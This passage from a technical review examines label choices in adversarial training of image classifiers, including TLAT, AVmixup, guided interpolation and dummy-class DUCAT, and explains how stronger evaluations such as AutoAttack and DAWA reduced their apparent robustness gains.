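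Separating those two possibilities requires labels that do not come from a network. Researchers could compare a teacher's targets with many people's votes on the same perturbed images, then train on each. They could also use a dataset such as the artificial curves, where a known rule gives the label even after the numbers that generate a curve are changed. If such labels were certain and soft targets still improved robustness, reducing label noise could not be the reason. To test shared features directly, researchers would have to suppress them while leaving the targets unchanged.

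## Targets that name a second class

Attacks often move the features of a cat image close to the mean features of the dog class. The most direct way to reflect this in training is to use a mixed target that assigns some probability to "dog". Unlike label smoothing, which spreads probability across all classes, a mixed target assigns it to one specific wrong class. A targeted attack already specifies that class, so no teacher network is needed to identify it.

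### Labelling an image with the attack's target

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2020), in *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training*, introduced a simple version called Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training (TLAT). For each image with inherited label $y$, TLAT draws a random target class $t$ and a random budget $\epsilon$ of up to 0.025 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or about 6/255. It perturbs the image toward $t$ with one step of targeted FGSM. The network then trains on unperturbed images with their usual labels, and on the perturbed image with the target

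$$q = (1-\epsilon)\,y + \epsilon\, t$$

where $y$ and $t$ are both one-hot. At the largest budget, a cat perturbed toward "dog" has a target of 0.975 cat and 0.025 dog. The average weight on the attack label over the whole of training is half that, 0.0125. Using one number for both the pixel change and the label weight is only a convention. On a pixel scale from 0 to 255, the same perturbation would have a budget of 6.4, which could not serve as a probability.

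Laugros and colleagues reasoned that the perturbation adds non-robust features of the target class, so the label should include that class too. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 100,000 images from 100 ImageNet classes and compared their accuracy on 10,000 clean test images.

| Attack in training | Target for perturbed images | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 73.3% |
| FGSM, untargeted | Inherited label | 65.8% |
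| FGSM, targeted | Inherited label | 68.3% |
| FGSM, targeted | Inherited label, smoothed by $\epsilon$ | 67.1% |
| FGSM, targeted | TLAT | 69.4% |

TLAT lost the least clean accuracy, but switching from an untargeted to a targeted attack accounts for 2.5 points of its 3.6-point advantage over ordinary FGSM training. The mixed label added the other 1.1 points, or 110 test images. Laugros and colleagues trained one network for each method, and the sampling error of each accuracy is about half a point, so the 1.1-point difference could be partly chance.

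The smoothed network is a useful control because TLAT chooses its target classes at random. If the network could not identify which class an attack had aimed at, its targets would average out to almost exactly the smoothed label. Any real advantage over smoothing must therefore come from recognising the target class in the perturbation. The small weight on that class also has a large effect on the logits. To match a target of 0.975 cat and 0.025 dog, the network needs a "cat" logit 3.7 higher than its "dog" logit. To match the smoothed label, which gives "dog" only 0.00025, it needs a gap of 8.3.

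The published comparison of the labelling methods covers only clean accuracy, so it does not show whether the attack label made the network more or less robust than a one-hot label would have. Under ten steps of untargeted PGD with a budget of 0.04, larger than any budget used in training, the TLAT network's accuracy fell to about 7%, a tenth of its clean accuracy. Under PGD aimed at the least likely class, it fell to about 51%, or 74% of its clean accuracy.

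The weak training attack is one reason for the 7%, since networks trained on one-step examples usually fail against iterated attacks. Laugros and colleagues expected an iterated attack to help but did not try one because of the extra training time. TLAT also trains the network to recognise the pattern that the attacker added, while adversarial training is supposed to make the network ignore such patterns. With a stronger attack in training, the mixed label might therefore improve clean accuracy but reduce robustness.

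### Labels that move away from the attack's target

Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, chose nearly the opposite label. Their method moves each image one step toward its most confusing class, the wrong class to which the network gives the highest probability. It then changes the label in the direction that raises the loss. Moving target probability to a class raises the loss most when the network considers that class unlikely, so the most confusing class gets almost nothing. If $p_k$ is the network's probability for wrong class $k$ and $v_k = -\ln p_k$, that class receives the share

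$$s_k = \frac{v_k - v_{\min} + \gamma}{\sum_j (v_j - v_{\min} + \gamma)}$$

of the probability taken from the correct class. Here $v_{\min}$ is the value for the most confusing class, $\gamma$ is a small constant such as 0.01, and the sum covers all wrong classes. The total amount moved is as large as possible while the correct class keeps at least nine times the weight of any other.

Suppose a network gives a picture of a cat probabilities of 0.70 cat, 0.20 dog, 0.08 frog and 0.02 ship. The attack pushes the image toward "dog", but the new target is 0.865 cat, 0.0004 dog, 0.039 frog and 0.096 ship. Wang and Zhang designed such targets, which make little sense as descriptions of the picture, to make the loss less sensitive to changes in the image. They had found that adversarially trained networks have much smaller gradients than undefended ones.

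Most of the benefit came from softening the label at all. With a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, accuracy under 20-step PGD was 43.4% with one-hot labels, 53.3% with even smoothing and 55.3% with the adversarial labels. Their best network, trained for longer and with perturbations of up to 4/255, scored 63.7% under 100-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 47.2% for their own copy of ordinary adversarial training.

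Wang and Zhang checked for misleading gradients by attacking one of their networks with examples made on others. These transferred attacks were weaker than direct ones, which they took as a good sign. But AutoAttack later reduced the best network's robust accuracy to 26.93%, far below the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' original network. Transferred attacks can reveal misleading gradients, as they did for the smoothed networks described earlier, but a network can pass this test and still have them.

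### Interpolating beyond the adversarial example

Lee, Lee and Yoon (2020), in *Adversarial Vertex Mixup*, extended the attack past its own end point. If $\delta$ is the perturbation that PGD finds for an image $x$, the "adversarial vertex" is $x + \gamma\delta$, with $\gamma = 2$ in their main CIFAR-10 experiments. Their method, AVmixup, trains on a random point between the image and the vertex, and interpolates the label in the same proportion:

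$$\hat x = \alpha x + (1-\alpha)(x + \gamma\delta), \qquad \hat q = \alpha\, q_1 + (1-\alpha)\, q_2$$

The number $\alpha$ is random between 0 and 1, $q_1$ is the target at the original image and $q_2$ is the target at the vertex. On CIFAR-10, $q_1$ was one-hot and $q_2$ gave each of the ten classes 0.1. The ordinary adversarial example lies halfway to the vertex, so the target for a perturbed cat image there is 0.55 for "cat" and 0.05 for every other class. AVmixup's targets therefore name no second class, and the method amounts to label smoothing that increases with distance from the original image.

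Lee and colleagues justify the soft labels with an argument about the variance of features. They consider two classes of Gaussian data, a linear classifier and $n$ training examples. They compare a bound on the error for clean data with standard deviation $\sigma_s$ with a bound on the error for attacked data with standard deviation $\sigma_r$. With high probability the bounds can be equal if

$$\epsilon \le \frac{(2\sqrt{n}-1)(1-\sigma_r/\sigma_s)}{2\sqrt{n}+4\sigma_s}$$

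For $n = 100$ and $\sigma_s = 1$, halving the standard deviation allows a budget of about 0.40, while leaving it unchanged allows none. In this model, performing as well under attack as on clean data requires features that vary less.

A second model describes how adversarial training could end up with features that vary too much. It has one strong feature with little noise and $d$ weak, noisy ones. In a small training set, $c$ of the weak features happen to look as reliable as the strong one. The classifier's weights are positive and add up to 1. To minimise variance on the training set, it should ignore the other $d-c$ weak features, but to minimise variance on new data, it should give each of them a weight of

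$$\frac{c}{cd + 2c + 1}$$

For $d = 100$ and $c = 20$, this is 0.0098 each, and together 78% of the total weight. Lee and colleagues call the resulting error adversarial feature overfitting and argue that soft labels keep these weights from falling to zero.

Lower variance does not always make this classifier more robust, though. Suppose the weak features have an average of $0.1y$ and a noise level of 1, and the strong feature has negligible noise. Because the weights add up to 1, an attack with budget $\epsilon$ shifts the score by $\epsilon$ toward the wrong class. At a budget of 0.05, replacing the training-set weights with the ones that minimise variance on new data raises robust accuracy from 67% to 73%. At 0.2, it lowers robust accuracy from 39% to 18%, because the classifier now relies more on weak features that the attack can reverse. The argument also supports soft labels in general,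 and gives no specific reason to extrapolate to a vertex.

The table shows results for a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. CW is PGD with a loss based on the margin between logits. In the smoothed labels, the correct class has a value of 0.8.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | CW, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot labels | 86.88% | 46.34% | 47.35% |
| Smoothed labels | 87.28% | 50.87% | 50.60% |
| AVmixup | 93.24% | 58.23% | 53.63% |

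AVmixup's advantage over one-hot labels fell from 11.9 points under PGD to 6.3 under CW, and its advantage over plain smoothing fell from 7.4 to 3.0. Lee and colleagues warn that the method may not withstand attacks that differ from those used in training. To counter this, they combined AVmixup with Feature Scatter, a method that generates more varied adversarial examples. Accuracy rose to 82.31% under PGD and 71.88% under CW. But AutoAttack has reduced the accuracy of a network trained with Feature Scatter alone from a reported 60.6% to 36.64%, so the combination's high PGD scores are weak evidence of robustness.

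The best label settings for the combination are also hard to interpret as estimates of what the images show. They gave the correct class 0.5 on the original image and 0.7 on the perturbed one, which would imply that the attack made the image clearer. Changing 0.7 to 0.5 lowered accuracy under PGD from 82.31% to 71.55%.

### Ordinary mixup

AVmixup takes its name from mixup, an augmentation method that blends two training images and their labels:

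$$\bar x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda) x_j, \qquad \bar q = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda) y_j$$

If $\lambda = 0.7$, a blend of a cat and a ship has a target of 0.7 cat and 0.3 ship, and a person can see both in the picture. In TLAT, the second class comes from a perturbation that is hard to see. AVmixup does not use a second image.

Laugros and colleagues combined mixup with TLAT in a method called M-TLAT, which blends two images and then perturbs the blend. If the attack pushes the example above toward "frog" with $\epsilon = 0.02$, the target becomes 0.686 cat, 0.294 ship and 0.02 frog. Adding mixup offset TLAT's loss of clean accuracy. It also helped with some ordinary image defects, such as fog. Under fog, TLAT alone kept only 15% of its clean accuracy, compared with 48% for standard training. M-TLAT networks kept more of their accuracy than standard ones under all nineteen kinds of defect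 tested. Under untargeted PGD, however, they kept only 8% or 9% of it.

Mixup conflicts with adversarial training in that it trains the network to become steadily less confident in "cat" as an image moves toward a ship. *Guided Interpolation for Adversarial Training* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) argues that a robust network should keep its prediction constant around each image and change it sharply between classes. The paper tested Interpolated Adversarial Training, a 2019 method that applies mixup to both clean and adversarial images. With a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, the method reached 95.79% clean accuracy and 50.85% under PGD, but only 11.51% under AutoAttack. A gradual change between classes would not by itself explain such a large gap between the two attacks, so misleading gradients probably contributed.

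Their own method blends only images that the current network misclassifies under attack, and it always mixes them in equal parts. This gives the network more training images that the attack can still flip, and avoids training it on every intermediate proportion. The gains were much smaller under AutoAttack than under PGD. The table shows CIFAR-10 results at each network's best checkpoint.

| Network | Training | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
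|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial training | 51.05% | 47.25% |
| ResNet-18 | With guided interpolation | 53.57% | 47.91% |
| Wide ResNet | Adversarial training | 53.66% | 50.96% |
| Wide ResNet | With guided interpolation | 55.92% | 51.92% |

At the last checkpoint, the ResNet-18's AutoAttack accuracy rose from 43.28% to 45.59%, so the blends also reduced robust overfitting somewhat. At the best checkpoint, guided interpolation raised AutoAttack accuracy by 0.8 points for TRADES and by 2.6 points for GAIRAT, a less robust method that gives more weight to images near the decision boundary. But it lowered the accuracy of a fast method based on one-step attacks.

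### An extra class for perturbed images

The second class can be a new one added to the original classes. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, gave every class a "dummy" partner, so that an attacked image of a cat could go into the dummy class for "cat".

Wang and colleagues started from images that seemed impossible to defend. They trained four ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 using ordinary adversarial training and three variants of it, TRADES, MART, and Consistency-AT. Under a ten-step PGD attack, all four networks classified correctly or all four misclassified more than 80% of test images, with up to 40% misclassified by all four. An adversarial example that succeeded or failed against one network tended to do the same against the other three. Wang and colleagues concluded that requiring a perturbed image to have the same class as the original is too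 strict.

The shared failures could also come from the limits of a small network. The best network on RobustBench misclassifies 26% of CIFAR-10 test images under AutoAttack. If all four ResNet-18 networks fail on 40% of the images, the best network must still assign the inherited label to at least a third of those images under attack, so the inherited label does not prevent robust classification of that third.

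DUCAT doubles the number of outputs from $C$ to $2C$, giving each class a dummy partner. Its "two-hot" targets divide the probability between a class and its partner. The target for a clean cat image puts most of the weight on "cat" and the rest on "dummy cat", and the target for an attacked cat image does the reverse, for example 0.2 cat and 0.8 dummy cat. When the trained network predicts a dummy class, a final step converts it back to the original class. Wang and colleagues also tried one-hot targets that completely separated clean and attacked images. The network trained on these targets did very well under the PGD attack used in training, but its accuracy collapsed under AutoAttack.

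The second class in DUCAT marks the image as perturbed, whereas in TLAT it identifies the class the attack aimed at. "Cat" and "dummy cat" both refer to a cat, so mixing them does not correct any ambiguity between cats and dogs.

In the reported CIFAR-10 results, DUCAT with ordinary adversarial training raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 88.81% and AutoAttack accuracy from 46.74% to 58.61%. With TRADES, it lowered clean accuracy from 79.67% to 77.74% and raised AutoAttack accuracy only from 47.62% to 48.17%.

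### Why the standard test missed the problem

Yu, Feng and colleagues re-evaluated DUCAT in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (March 2026) and found that the improvement in robustness disappeared. An ordinary untargeted attack on a cat image tries to make any other class score higher than "cat". In a DUCAT network, the easiest alternative is usually "dummy cat", because training put attacked cats there. If the attack ends in that class, it has met its own goal, but the network's final step turns the answer back into "cat" and the test counts the image as correctly classified.

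DAWA attacks a class and its dummy partner together, and an attack counts as successful only if the final prediction is wrong. The table compares the results with those for networks without dummy classes.

| Dataset and base method | No dummy classes, AutoAttack | DUCAT, AutoAttack | DUCAT, DAWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 46.74% | 58.61% | 29.52% |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 46.70% | 50.18% | 39.83% |
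| CIFAR-10, Consistency-AT | 47.72% | 57.18% | 31.32% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 25.02% | 25.20% | 10.55% |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 25.00% | 27.44% | 17.33% |
| CIFAR-100, Consistency-AT | 25.39% | 25.66% | 14.21% |

In all six cases, the network with dummy classes was less robust than the one without them. The difference does not come from more computation, since DAWA used 1,000 steps for these results and AutoAttack used 4,900. A 100-step version of DAWA had already reduced the first network's accuracy to 32.01%.

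In the earlier results, the first network's accuracy was 62.71% under PGD but 73.03% under a margin-based attack. This was a warning sign, because margin-based attacks are usually at least as strong as PGD against soft-label defences. A margin-based attack raises the score of the correct class's strongest rival, which here was probably the harmless dummy class.

On CIFAR-10, dummy classes raised the clean accuracy of ordinary adversarial training and Consistency-AT by about 6 points each, but their robust accuracy fell by 17 and 16 points. MART gained 2.7 points of clean accuracy and lost 6.9 points of robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, MART again gained and lost the least. This pattern resembles the familiar trade-off between clean and robust accuracy that DUCAT was supposed to relax. Yu and colleagues did not report results for TRADES with dummy classes, so the half-point gain for TRADES remains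 untested against DAWA.

### The gains that survive

Among the methods tested with AutoAttack or, for dummy classes, with DAWA, only guided interpolation kept its gains. At the best checkpoint, these are below one point over ordinary adversarial training and TRADES, and 2.6 points over the weaker GAIRAT. Its mixed labels describe two objects that are both visible in the picture, so its gains are no evidence that a label should include the class an attack aims at.

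TLAT is the only one of these methods that includes that class, and its measured advantage is 1.1 points of clean accuracy. A stronger test would train with iterated targeted attacks and compare the inherited label alone with mixtures that add either the attack label or an unrelated class at the same weight, using the same perturbed images throughout. If only the attack label improved accuracy under AutoAttack, the identity of the second class would matter. If the unrelated class worked equally well, the benefit would come from softer targets.
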